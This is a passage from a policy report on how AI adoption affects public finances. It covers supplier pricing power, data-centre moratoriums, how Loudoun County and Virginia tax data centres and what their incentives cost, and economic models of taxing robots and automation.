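The 2.9% is probably too high, because Bastani and colleagues assume that pensions and other benefits grow as fast as total output, including the output that pays foreign owners. If benefits followed wages instead, they would grow much more slowly. On the other hand, the model leaves out permanent job losses, which makes its outlook more favourable. The gap between 2.9% and 0.8% is more useful, because it suggests that an importing country's budget depends heavily on whether it can tax foreign suppliers, which is largely a matter of cross-border tax rules.

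Wossnig simulates the process over a longer period, for a country that pays foreign companies about an eighth of its output in licence fees for AI. Taxes on corporate profits, robots and computing power leave most of these fees untaxed. Over time foreigners also come to own about 70% of the country's capital, and almost all of it if the fees grow as AI spreads. Wossnig assumes the one-eighth share rather than estimating it, but regards it as conservative. The results are presented as conditional on the model, not as forecasts.

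### Why regulation may not help other countries

A country that cannot tax the gains might try to keep AI out of certain jobs. It could require a person to approve every decision, ban AI from sensitive work, or make AI costly to deploy. Leicht gives three reasons why this would fail outside the United States.

He expects AI to become part of most economic activity. Europe could fall behind in the technology industry without its other industries suffering much, but a country that keeps advanced AI out of its whole economy would fall behind in nearly everything it sells.

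Delay also leaves workers more exposed later. People who use AI well are harder to replace because the gap between their output and an AI agent's is smaller. If a country slows the spread of AI, its workers get less practice with it, and agents have a larger advantage over them when they arrive.

The third reason is political. The US administration opposes extensive foreign regulation of American AI companies and has shown it will use trade, military support and intelligence cooperation to pressure other governments. Leicht expects it to use access to AI models in the same way.

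These arguments concern broad restrictions and have less force against narrow ones, such as a rule that a pharmacist must check each prescription. That rule would not make exporters less competitive, and it would treat American and domestic software alike. Leicht's claim that American workers will learn to use AI faster than others is a prediction based on the United States' record with start-ups and its current policies.

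His alternative is for other countries to secure a lasting share of the industry, for example by exchanging valuable data for a share of AI companies' profits. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that these countries can compete, and even lead, in putting the most advanced AI to good use in their governments and economies. In the worked example, this means relying on the 60 that employers save rather than the 40 that suppliers earn.

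Leicht proposes that countries offer data centres to AI companies in exchange for access to new models on the same terms as American customers, rather than for tax revenue. AI companies are short of computing power, so he thinks a country that could provide a gigawatt within one to two years could get such a deal. An AI company with data centres in Britain, for example, would have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting Britain off.

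No government has yet signed a deal of this kind, and earlier agreements have proved fragile. Leicht notes that the United States brought food safety standards into talks over its technology partnership with Britain, and that OpenAI withdrew from a planned British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

### What happens when the supplier has market power

The fee of 40 in the worked job is less than half of what the worker cost. A supplier without serious competitors would charge more. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys AI from a single foreign company.

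1. The country has two sectors, both of which sell only to domestic customers. One uses only human workers. In the other, many competing firms each sell a slightly different product and can adopt AI.
2. The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit a firm produces and an access fee that each firm pays whatever its output.
3. Adoption is all or nothing. A firm that adopts AI no longer needs unskilled workers, though it may still need skilled ones.
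4. Displaced workers move to the other sector. Each additional worker there adds less than the one before, so wages for unskilled work fall.
5. Both fees go abroad, and this income leakage reduces what people in the country can spend.

The supplier can raise its fees until firms would rather go back to human workers. Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier. It is lower than it first appears. Once most firms have adopted AI, displaced workers accept lower pay, so employing people becomes cheaper and the supplier has to keep its fees low enough to compete with them. The highest usage fee it can charge is

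h × (F / (F + φ))^(1 / (σ − 1)) − s

Here h is the cost of producing one unit with human workers at the new, lower wages, and s is the cost of the skilled labour that a firm using AI still needs. F is a firm's other fixed cost, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' products.

Suppose a unit cost 100 to produce before AI and would now cost 87 with human workers, because wages have fallen. Skilled labour costs 30 per unit and σ is 4. With no access fee, the supplier can charge up to 57 per unit. If it adds an access fee equal to a quarter of the firm's other fixed costs, it can charge at most about 51 per unit.

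Capping only the access fee or only the usage fee does little good, because the supplier can raise the other. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government would have to regulate both.

High fees can leave the country worse off than it was without AI. In the model, living standards depend on the product's price, how many firms people can choose from, and national income. If households spend half their money on products made with AI, a low usage fee of 20 means a unit costs 50 instead of 100, and households are better off unless their income falls by more than a quarter. At the limit of 57, a unit costs 87, and a fall in income of 6 or 7% cancels the benefit. At the same wages, replacing part of the usage fee with an access fee doesn't change living standards, because the benefit of a lower price is cancelled by having fewer firms to choose from.

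Each firm still adopts AI because it compares only its own costs. It ignores that its payments leave the country and that the workers it lays off push down other people's wages. This is the best theoretical reason for a government to intervene.

Cheap AI can push unskilled workers into worse-paid work, and their real wages can fall again if the supplier then raises its price. When adoption is all or nothing, a moderate price rise makes products more expensive but brings back no jobs, although economists would normally expect firms to rehire some workers. Athey and Scott Morton find exceptions, such as when the sector that takes in displaced workers needs skilled and unskilled people in nearly fixed proportions. A higher AI price can then raise unskilled pay.

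The worked job gives a similar result. If employers can hire displaced workers for 70, the supplier cannot charge more than 70. At that fee the employer saves 30 and pays 6 in tax, and the re-employed worker pays 21. Total revenue is 27, compared with 30 from the original job. With full re-employment, importing raises less revenue than a secure job once the fee passes 55. National income is 100, the same as before AI, so the entire gain goes abroad. If one displaced worker in five finds no job, national income falls to 86.

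How likely this is depends on competition between suppliers, and the evidence is mixed. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) warns of significant risks to competition across the industry, but reports that the largest technology companies face some rivalry from specialised AI model developers, prices have fallen and performance has kept improving. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (2026), Firooz, Leduc and Liu use a related model to predict that wider adoption would probably make the industries that use AI less concentrated, whereas access fees in Athey and Scott Morton's model drive firms out. Falling model prices are reassuring for now, but they are weaker evidence about the price of agents that replace whole jobs, where Leicht expects margins to last.

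### Moratoriums and the case for delay

The most prominent proposals to abstain in the United States would stop data centre construction. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including any site above 20 megawatts with high-power server racks or liquid cooling. The ban would last until Congress passed laws to review AI products before release, prevent job displacement, share the industry's wealth, and protect electricity bills and the environment. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June, and Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine Democratic co-sponsors. The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez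 and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

States have gone further, and in July 2026 New York became the first to impose a statewide moratorium, which covers data centres that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Legislators in fourteen states have introduced restrictions, and Maine's legislature approved a moratorium before the governor vetoed it. New York's order lasts up to a year while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the electricity grid (Associated Press, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). By early December a bill with strict permanent rules was on its way to the governor (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

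A ban on building data centres does not stop New York employers from replacing staff with AI that runs in Virginia or Texas. In the worked example, a state that bans data centres but allows AI moves from 16 to 12 and protects no jobs. Lower electricity bills, which are a large part of New York's reasoning, may justify that drop, but the ban does not help income tax receipts.

Sanders's bill tries to deal with this problem at the national level. It would also forbid exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Because American companies design the leading AI chips, such a ban could make computing power scarce everywhere and slow the replacement of workers abroad as well as at home. Leicht argues in his interview with 80,000 Hours that a pause in the United States alone would crash the stock market and give China time to catch up in chipmaking,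 while computing power accumulated in other countries. He thinks a pause would need a detailed international treaty, and that a coalition united mainly by dislike of AI would lose interest before anyone had negotiated one.

A more modest case for delay is that workers need time. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) argue that an AI company that cares about the stability of the labour market should charge more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, especially when its AI may displace people on low incomes. If the company cares about the welfare of society as a whole, it should charge close to cost, because the gains in efficiency outweigh the harm to those who lose out. If a government applied the same reasoning to a temporary tax or restriction, it would favour a short delay over a long one. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

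Suppose, in the worked job, that half of displaced workers would find new jobs if employers adopted AI now. Importing would then yield 22.5 a year. If a two-year delay kept every job, the government would collect 30 a year, or 15 more over the two years. If it also retrained people during the delay, so that 70% of them later found work, it would collect a further 4.2 a year after the delay ended. But if foreign competitors took half of the jobs during the delay, revenue in that period would fall to about 20 a year, less than from importing at once. The firms that closed would also not be there to pay tax on their savings from AI.

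Leicht's warning about sudden mass layoffs applies to the second case. In the first, delay works because customers cannot go elsewhere and the government uses the time for training or hiring programmes, without which a pause would only postpone the loss.

Weak competition between suppliers is a third reason to wait. If the fee is 70 today and new entrants will bring it down to 40, a government that expects full re-employment would collect 27 from importing now, or 33 from importing later and 30 from a secure job in the meantime. Athey and Scott Morton would rather regulate the fees or encourage competition, for instance from open models that anyone can download and run. A small country may have little power to regulate a foreign supplier, but they suggest it could gain some bargaining power by controlling its data or access to its financial system.

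Adopting AI too completely also carries a risk. If domestic firms lose skills that would be expensive to rebuild, the country can no longer threaten to do without the supplier, and the supplier may raise its price. Keeping some human capacity in essential services would protect against that, but the country would save less today.

### Conditions for each course

A country can choose differently for different parts of its economy. Abstaining raises the most revenue where foreign firms cannot take over the work, displaced workers have poor job prospects, and a few suppliers set the price of AI. Even there, a rule for a particular occupation is better than a general ban, because the same AI system may replace a job sheltered from foreign competition in one firm and keep an exporter in business in another.

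Importing AI is better than abstaining where customers can buy from abroad, or where most displaced workers soon find reasonably paid work. A ministry can check the first condition by using trade statistics to see how much of each occupation's work already crosses borders. It can check the second by comparing the AI fee with what displaced workers earn in their next jobs. If AI costs 40 and displaced workers typically earn 70 in their next jobs, at least 57% must find work before the country gains, and about 86% before the treasury can be sure of collecting more than it would from secure jobs.

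Hosting data centres is better than importing AI only if the extra tax exceeds what the government gives up to attract them. In the worked example the extra tax is 4, so a tax break or subsidy worth 5 would make hosting worse for the budget than importing. The calculation changes if the country also hosts the AI company, because it can then tax the company's fees, including those from abroad, as well as the saving. It also changes if a data centre gives the country's firms access to models they could not otherwise buy, but a government that hosts for that reason should not count on the data centre to fund unemployment benefits.

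## Judging what a data centre adds to the tax base

A data centre pays several taxes to different levels of government. The government that gives a tax break is often not the one that collects most of the revenue, so a deal can raise revenue for a county while it costs the state or country money.

### Who collects which tax

Loudoun County, Virginia, claims the highest concentration of data centres in the world. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) shows that operators spent about 68% of their fiscal year 2025 investment on tax-exempt equipment and software, mostly servers. At that ratio, a company building a $1 billion data centre in Loudoun would spend about $680 million on equipment and software and $320 million on land and buildings.

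| Tax | Who receives it | Yield in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | County | $16.9 million |
| Land and buildings | County | $2.6 million |
| Sales tax on servers | Mostly the state | None (about $40 million without the exemption) |
| Electricity | State | Depends on power use, up to a cap |
| Workers' pay | Mostly the federal government | $1.5 million |
| Profit | Federal government and state | Depends on where the owner reports it |

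The pay figure assumes 50 permanent staff who earn $100,000 each and pay 30% in tax. Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, puts typical staffing at about 50, according to News-Press NOW. Construction can temporarily employ up to 1,500 people.

If the company keeps the same servers for five years, the county collects an average of $11.6 million a year. That equals the tax from about 390 jobs that each yield $30,000 in tax a year. The average is within the range of $8 million to $26 million a year in state and local tax that *Powering Innovation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives for a mature $1 billion site.

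Profits are the hardest part of the tax base to predict. Many owners of data centres in Loudoun are real estate investment trusts, which must pay out at least 90% of their net income to shareholders and so owe little or no corporate tax. Investors also often avoid the tax on property transfers by buying the company that holds a building instead of the building itself, according to *Taxation of Data Centers* (Williams and Rivard, 2023), a presentation by two of the county's tax officials.

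Few other countries could collect every tax in the table. Businesses can reclaim value-added tax on servers, and many countries lack the annual tax on business equipment that Virginia's counties charge.

### How Loudoun taxes servers

Loudoun charges $4.15 a year for every $100 of equipment value. By March 1, each business declares the equipment it had in the county on January 1 and the price it originally paid. The county then values the equipment at a percentage of that price. According to the tax adviser DMA, the 2026 schedule uses 60% in the first year, then 45%, 30%, 15%, 10%, and 5% from the sixth year on.

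The example's $680 million of servers therefore yields $16.9 million in tax in the first year, $12.7 million in the second and $2.8 million in the fifth. Receipts recover only when the owner buys new servers, typically about every five years.

Loudoun County expects $1.3 billion from data centres this year (Sowers, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, 2026). *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (Marketplace, 2026) puts their share of the county's tax revenue at almost 40%. The Loudoun Coalition, a residents' group, counts only local taxes and gets 45%, and it attributes 69% of this year's increase to data centres (*FY 2027 Budget Overview*, 2026). The money has paid for schools and roads, and the county has cut its property tax rate from $1.285 per $100 in fiscal year 2012 to $0.805.

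Data centres are valuable to a county because they bring in few residents who need schools or social services. Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry?* reports that Loudoun County collects about ten dollars in tax for every dollar it spends on services for data centres, and neighbouring Prince William County collects twelve. An advocacy sheet, UA Get Involved's *Data Centers Can Strengthen Local Budgets & Economies*, puts Loudoun's return at 26 to 1. The difference matters little to the budget because, on $1.3 billion of tax, services cost $130 million at the lower ratio and $50 million at the higher one, so the county keeps about $1.2 billion either way.

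Even so, hosting on this scale would replace little of the wage tax at risk nationally. If each lost job costs governments $30,000 a year, Loudoun's receipts would cover the loss from about 43,000 jobs. If AI permanently replaced one American worker in ten, roughly $330 billion a year would be at risk, about 250 times what Loudoun collects.

### The risk of relying on one industry

Because servers lose value quickly, Loudoun has to keep approving new data centres to keep its receipts growing. Residents increasingly object to the noise, power use and water use. One retired teacher told Marketplace she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop the construction.

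In 2023 the county set up a Revenue Stabilization Fund, with a target of 10% of the yearly property taxes from data centres. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reports a plan to increase the fund to $127.7 million.

The fund would cover a bad year but not a lasting decline. Suppose equipment supplies half of Loudoun's $1.3 billion in data-centre revenue, as it did in Prince William in 2024, and companies have been buying the same amount each year. If purchases then fell by a third and stayed there, the county would lose about $81 million in the first year and $142 million in the second. The fund would run out during the second year, and the yearly loss would keep rising to about $217 million.

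Loudoun Coalition wants the county to slow the growth of its spending and use surplus data-centre tax to avoid new debt. Louisa County, also in Virginia, has similarly paid cash for $30 million of building projects this year, according to Cville Right Now. One-off spending is a better use of this money than permanent tax cuts or new staff, because a county can stop it when receipts fall.

Collecting the tax also takes effort. Williams and Rivard describe operators who refuse to name the companies renting space from them, citing confidentiality agreements. Some of those tenants never declare their servers. Loudoun had to issue a summons to one large owner to get records. Another company listed "rebates" as assets with negative value, which lowered its tax bill, and the state took ten months to issue guidance on whether that was allowed.

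### Virginia's sales-tax exemption

Virginia exempts data centres from sales tax on servers, the software that runs them, chillers and backup generators, including replacements. In return, operators generally have to invest $150 million and create at least 50 jobs (Axios, *Watchdog*, 2025). The exemption saved them $1.29 billion in fiscal year 2024 and $1.94 billion in 2025. The 2025 saving is about 4% of what they invested that year, and more than $200,000 for each of the 9,395 people who work at the sites.

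JLARC found that every $1 million of exemption produced 84 jobs and $6.1 million in personal income, more than any other type of incentive except grants (Cardinal News, 2026). But the state recovered only 48 cents in tax for each dollar it gave up. The personal income goes to residents, and the state collects only the tax on it, though Cardinal News columnist Dwayne Yancey treats the 6.1-to-1 ratio as a return on investment.

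Defenders of the exemption also argue from principle that a sales tax is meant to fall on household spending. On this view, not taxing servers is normal, and the unfairness is that other businesses do not get the same treatment.

In 2026 Louise Lucas, who chairs the Virginia Senate's finance committee, wanted to collect the $1.9 billion, but Governor Abigail Spanberger refused to break the state's promise to the operators. In June, after months of deadlock, legislators kept the exemption and added a capped tax on data centres' electricity use (Aton, 2026, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). They will probably revisit the issue in 2028 (Khalil, 2026, *Negotiators reveal $207B Virginia budget compromise*).

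### Whether the incentive changes where companies build

An exemption costs a government money only on data centres that would have come anyway. Let T be the tax a group of data centres pays with the exemption, E the sales tax they avoid, and b the share of them that would have gone elsewhere without it. With the exemption, governments collect T. Without it, they collect (1 − b) × (T + E). The exemption raises revenue when

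b > E / (T + E)

The Department of Taxation estimates that the data centres covered by the exemption in fiscal year 2025 will pay $3.07 billion in state and local tax over five years. The exemption saved them $1.94 billion, so it increases tax revenue if more than about 39% of the investment would not have happened without it.

| Share that depended on the exemption | Revenue with it | Revenue without it | Effect of the exemption |
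|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $3.07 billion | $0.50 billion | $2.57 billion gain |
| 30% | $3.07 billion | $3.51 billion | $0.44 billion loss |
| 12% | $3.07 billion | $4.41 billion | $1.34 billion loss |

The 90% comes from a 2019 review by JLARC, which reasoned that states were competing harder for data centres. The other two come from *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill, 2026), a draft by a summer intern at the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank. Hill's own county estimates are unfinished, so the draft is useful for the research it gathers. Georgia's state auditors assumed 30% and found that the state's exemption lost money. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 34 estimates for business incentives of all kinds and found a typical share of about 12%.

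The Department of Taxation reports a smaller gain at 90%, because it subtracts the exemption from the tax that data centres pay. That counts the cost twice, since the $3.07 billion already excludes the uncollected sales tax. Other choices in its analysis make the exemption look better, such as treating existing jobs as though they might have disappeared, omitting local incentives and relying on operators' self-reported figures. But its five-year window leaves out later property tax on the buildings.

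Recent tax increases in Prince William County suggest that 90% is too high. The county charged $1.25 per $100 on data centres' computer equipment in the early 2020s, and Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* records the latest rise, to $4.50. On Loudoun's depreciation schedule, the full increase from $1.25 adds about 5% to the cost of servers over five years, nearly as much as the sales-tax exemption saves. Yet Prince William County (2025) reported continued heavy investment in computing equipment after the rate had reached $3.70, and expected more. The boom in AI demand may have hidden some losses, but few operators seem to have left because of a cost of that size.

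Bartik's 12% is probably too low for this case. More than 30 states exempt data centres' equipment from sales tax, so a state that ended its exemption alone would lose more business than one whose rivals ended theirs too. Hill cites research finding that state investment incentives mostly move activity across state lines. States could keep most of the investment and collect more tax if they scaled back these incentives together, but each has a reason to wait for the others to act first.

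The level of government matters as much as the total, because Virginia's budget is in effect subsidising Loudoun's. The state gives up about $1.6 billion of the $1.94 billion and can expect only $0.99 billion in tax over five years, so it comes out ahead only if more than about 62% of the investment depended on the exemption. Localities give up roughly $0.3 billion and collect $2.08 billion, so they gain if more than about 14% of the investment depended on it.

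*Data centers* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by the consultant Samir Tata, proposes an emergency charge of 1% on data-centre investment. The charge would have raised $330 million for the state in 2025, taking back about a sixth of the exemption. West Virginia shares the gains more directly. According to the West Virginia Treasury, part of the growth in property tax from large data centres goes to counties across the state, an electricity grid fund and income tax cuts.

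Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, found in 2025 that at least ten states were each giving up more than $100 million a year in tax revenue on data centres. Hill reports the group's estimate that states recover 30 to 48 cents in tax for each dollar they give up. Jobs are the weakest justification for that cost. Hill cites a 2026 study by Bahar and Wright, which found that a county's first large data centre raised private employment by 4 to 5% over five to six years. The gains came from very large sites and clusters, while single buildings that rent space to many customers produced no significant growth in information-sector jobs.

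### What a whole country keeps

A national government collects less tax from a data centre than a county does, because it often has no tax on property or equipment. It relies on taxes on pay and profit, and much of the investment never reaches domestic workers or companies.

Microsoft has pledged A$25 billion for Australia by 2029, and Amazon another A$20 billion. If the money is divided as it is in Virginia, about A$31 billion will go on servers and related equipment, nearly all of it imported. Foreign suppliers earn the profit on that equipment. Even the United States imports much of the equipment for its data centres, so its economy gains less than the headline spending.

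Australians disagree about what hosting is worth. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *To Avoid US-Style AI Backlash, Australian Data Centres Need Collective Sovereignty* reports that Senator David Pocock compares hosting data centres to Australia's gas industry, in which foreign companies extracted great value and paid too little tax. The Strategist's *Stability, alliances and renewables* (2025) argues on strategic grounds that investing in computing power is safer than building AI models and would give Australia some leverage over AI safety and the global rules for AI. It gives no estimate of tax revenue.

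Some countries also give up profit tax. In its February 2026 budget, India announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres to sell cloud services to customers abroad. Where a related company runs the data centre in India, the tax authorities would accept a profit of 15% on its costs. If running the site cost $100 million a year, the Indian company would report $15 million in profit and pay about $3.8 million in tax, however much the foreign company earned from its customers abroad.

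A tax holiday of more than 20 years is hard to justify when companies replace servers every five years. It also commits governments before they know how profitable AI will be. Bloomberg Law's *Data Center Tax Breaks' Public Impact Depends on Their Design* (2026) describes ten-year holidays in Singapore for efficient data centres, and argues that countries should review such deals in light of the 15% global minimum tax. Where that tax applies, another country may collect the tax the host gives up.

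### Why booked profits matter more than buildings in Ireland

Ireland collected about €28 billion in corporation tax in 2024, excluding a one-off payment from Apple, up from about €7 billion in 2015. Ten companies paid more than half of the 2024 total. Data centres use over a fifth of the country's metered electricity, but they are not the main reason for the revenue. Multinationals hold patents and software rights in Irish subsidiaries and sell to other countries from there, so they report much of their profit in Ireland, whose tax rate has long been low.

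The same revenue could arise without any servers, because most of the tax depends on where a company holds its patents and sales contracts. If a software company moved these out of Ireland but kept its data centre there, Ireland would lose most of the tax and its power grid would still have to supply the data centre.

Ireland collects roughly €5,000 per resident from corporation tax, and Loudoun collects about $2,900 per resident from data centres. Loudoun's figure is large for a county, but it depends on having more data centres than anywhere else in the world, a concentration that a whole country cannot easily match. Ireland's depends on attracting profits that other countries would like to tax, so other governments cannot all copy it. Both places rely heavily on a few companies for this revenue.

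A finance ministry should therefore ask where the operator will report its profit before asking how large the site will be. A data centre that earns a small fixed margin for its foreign owner, as in the Indian example, adds little to national revenue even if the owner's AI business is very profitable.

### Why every EU country wants its own site

Data centres are cheapest to run where power is cheap and the grid has spare capacity. Silicon Continent reports that businesses pay about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in Finland and 25 cents in Cyprus. Yet the EU allocated 12 planned AI sites to 12 different countries, including some with expensive power and slow permitting.

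The newsletter attributes this to the EU's lack of a shared budget large enough to spread the gains. In the United States, federal revenue is about 17% of GDP, so if a data centre added $1 billion to Virginia's economy, roughly $170 million would reach the federal budget, which also pays for services in Alabama. The EU's budget is just over 1% of GDP, so the same gain in Finland would add only about $10 million to it. A Cypriot minister therefore has good reason to prefer a small, expensive site at home.

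The argument is strongest for taxes on income and profit. Property taxes stay with the county even in the United States, and Virginia's dispute shows that a shared government does not guarantee a fair split of tax revenue. EU countries could still reduce the incentive to spread out sites by agreeing to share the tax from a jointly funded data centre or by taking ownership stakes in it. Either arrangement would let them choose the cheapest location without giving up all the revenue.

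### Negotiating with an operator

A host has the most bargaining power before it grants planning permission and a grid connection. Afterwards the operator cannot move the building, but it can put its next generation of servers elsewhere. The host should therefore settle terms in roughly this order:

1. Decide who pays for new power lines and generation, since those costs outlast any tax break. JLARC found that Virginia's data centres currently cover their costs, but it projected that a typical household's electricity bill could rise by $14 to $37 a month by 2040 because of their growth.
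2. Agree where the operator will report its profit and what margin the local company will earn. The host can also ask for computing capacity for universities and public services, or for a stake in the site.
3. Fix how the government will value buildings and equipment, and require the operator to name every tenant each year. This would prevent many of the problems that Williams and Rivard describe.
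4. Offer a tax break only if the project would otherwise go elsewhere. Any break should have a cap, an end date and repayment terms if the operator misses its targets.
5. Decide how to divide the revenue between local and national government, and how much to save for years when servers lose value faster than owners replace them.

CSIS recommends tying incentives to measurable results such as training, infrastructure and local hiring, rather than to the amount invested. That would help residents, but even if the operator offers training places, the host still needs to know how much tax it will pay.

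A deal is probably bad if its forecast counts construction jobs as permanent, or assumes equipment tax will stay at its first-year level despite depreciation. An uncapped tax exemption is another warning sign, because its cost grows with the industry. The cost of Virginia's exemption rose by half in a single year. The host should also be wary if one government grants the tax break and another receives the revenue, with no agreement to share it. If the operator will not disclose its tenants or say where it will report its profit, the host should count only the property tax and the staff's wage tax, and reject any incentive worth more than their total.

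## Deciding whether to tax automation at all

Hosting recovers only a small part of the wage tax at risk, so many proposals would tax automation itself. Most economists oppose this by default because they think a tax on machines or software makes a country poorer than other taxes that raise the same money. Exceptions to this view depend on what happens to replaced workers and how heavily the country already taxes wages.

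### Why economists usually oppose taxing machines

The objection rests on a theorem that Diamond and Mirrlees proved in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* in 1971. The theorem is about inputs, the things firms buy to make something else, such as robots or accounting software. It implies that a government that sets its other taxes well should leave the choice of inputs to firms, even if those other taxes discourage people from working or buying. Economists also derive the case for free trade from the theorem, according to *Optimal Inefficient Production*. Korinek and Lockwood's advice not to tax robots and computing power for now follows the same logic.

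Suppose a worker does a task for 100 a year and a machine could do it for 90. If the firm buys the machine and the worker produces 100 in another job, the country gains 10. A 15% tax on machines raises the machine's cost to 103.50, so the firm keeps the worker. The government collects nothing and the country loses the gain of 10. A tax on the finished product would avoid this loss, because the firm would owe the same amount either way and would still choose the cheaper method.

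The theorem needs strong assumptions. The government must be able to tax each good and each type of work at its own rate, and must have chosen those rates well. Firms must compete, and doubling their inputs must double their output, so that nobody earns economic rent. Diamond and Mirrlees call the absence of profits critical. In the example, the worker must also find another job that is just as productive. The economists who support a tax on automation each drop at least one of these assumptions.

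### When the tax system cannot tell workers apart

An engineer who works four months a year may earn as much as a machine operator who works all year. Income tax treats them alike, because the government observes their income but not their skills or hours. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) show how this can justify a robot tax. They use "robots" to mean anything that replaces workers in routine jobs and makes other workers more productive.

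In this model, robots lower the pay of routine workers and raise the pay of everyone else. The government would like to help routine workers by taxing low incomes lightly, but this tempts highly paid people to work less to get the same tax treatment. A robot tax narrows the pay gap, which weakens that temptation and lets the government be more generous to routine workers. The tax also makes production less efficient, so the best rate balances the two effects.

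Guerreiro and colleagues fit their model to the US pay gap between routine and other jobs and to the share of people in routine work. In the model, the best tax on robots is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and then zero. The tax falls as older routine workers retire. People in the model choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it, so supporting older routine workers doesn't affect anyone's training. Offering young people the same support would draw them into jobs that robots are taking over.

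A government might find it hard to let the tax expire. Some routine workers will always be unable to retrain any longer, so every future government in the model would be tempted to extend it. Slavík and Yazici, whose 2014 model Guerreiro and colleagues discuss, find that the best tax on equipment rises over time and becomes permanent. Their model has no technical progress and does not let people choose their skills. A ministry that favours a temporary tax is therefore relying on young people to avoid threatened occupations, which is harder when nobody knows which jobs AI will automate next.

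Guerreiro and colleagues reject Gates's argument that a robot tax should replace lost wage tax, because automation raises total tax revenue in their model. But the model omits unemployment and foreign AI suppliers, the two main reasons revenue might fall.

### Rates based on observed wages

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) calculates the tax rate more directly. In its formulas, the best tax depends mainly on how a technology changes wages at each level of the pay scale, so the paper can use measured wage effects instead of detailed assumptions about how robots and workers combine in production. One study it draws on found that each additional robot per 1,000 US workers lowered wages by about 0.4%, and that each robot in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers.

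*Should we tax robots?*, an article by Dizikes (2022) for MIT's news service, reports Costinot and Werning's estimate that a robot tax should be 1% to 3.7% of the robot's value. A $100,000 robot would be taxed $1,000 to $3,700. If it replaced 3.3 workers who earn $50,000 each, the employer would save $165,000 a year in wages, so the tax would seldom change the decision to automate. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

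The tax rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality rises, because each additional robot affects wages less than the one before. The estimate is also based on data about industrial robots from 1990 to 2007. Costinot and Werning's formulas would work for AI too, but applying them requires evidence on how AI changes wages at each pay level, which economists are only beginning to collect.

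*Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2023) finds that the best policy can be to subsidise robots. Routine workers often earn more than manual workers such as cleaners, so robots that reduce routine workers' pay widen the gap between them and professionals but narrow the gap between them and manual workers. In the paper's simulations, a subsidy is best while robots are expensive, and a tax becomes best as they get cheaper. But adjusting the income tax achieves most of the benefit, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing.

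AI could reverse the argument, since it may replace well-paid professionals. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) cites evidence that AI seems to reduce wage inequality, whereas earlier automation of routine tasks increased it. A tax that protected lawyers' pay would then widen the gap between lawyers and cleaners. In the paper's model, taxing AI becomes worthwhile only when cognitive workers start considering manual jobs, which could happen soon. A ministry could watch for this by tracking how many former office workers take manual jobs and what those jobs pay.

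### When replaced workers cannot borrow

In the models so far, the reason to tax automation is to reduce inequality. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, justify a tax even for a government that does not care about inequality.

Suppose a machine operator earns $50,000, falls to $20,000 during two years of retraining, and then earns $45,000 in a new occupation. Savings or a loan would let the operator spread the loss over many years, but most displaced workers cannot borrow against future pay, so they cut their spending sharply. An employer decides when to automate by comparing present and future profits at the market interest rate, but a dollar during those two years is worth far more to the operator than that rate implies. If firms automated a little more slowly, workers would keep more of their income in the years when they need it most, and the economy would give up relatively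 little.

Beraja and Zorzi fit their model to US data, including changes in pay by occupation since 1980. Without intervention, the economy in the model completes half of its automation in 16 years. The best policy extends this to 22 years with a tax that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to almost zero by year 25.

The gains are modest, with overall welfare rising by 0.20%. Displaced workers benefit as much as if their spending had risen by 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%.

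The argument also depends on the government being unable to give displaced workers enough money directly. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements worth about $20,000 per displaced worker would help them as much as the tax does. For the one million displaced workers in the earlier revenue example, that would cost $20 billion, which is about two years of the net tax loss and far more than the United States budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for people who lose jobs to imports. But a government willing to pay that much would have much less reason to slow automation.

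### The layoff trap

A different argument is that the workers firms replace are also their customers. Suppose seven firms share a market equally, and replacing one worker saves a firm 50 a year. The worker then spends 70 less on the industry's products. The firm that made the layoff loses only a seventh of that, or 10, so it gains 40. If every firm does the same, each saves 50 but loses 70 in sales, leaving it 20 worse off. A firm that alone kept its worker would do worse still, because it would lose 60 in sales from the other six layoffs and save nothing.

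This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, although all would do better by cooperating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, build a more general version. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate, and each additional task is harder to automate than the last. The shares are

firms deciding separately: (s − ℓ/N) / k

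firms deciding together: (s − ℓ) / k

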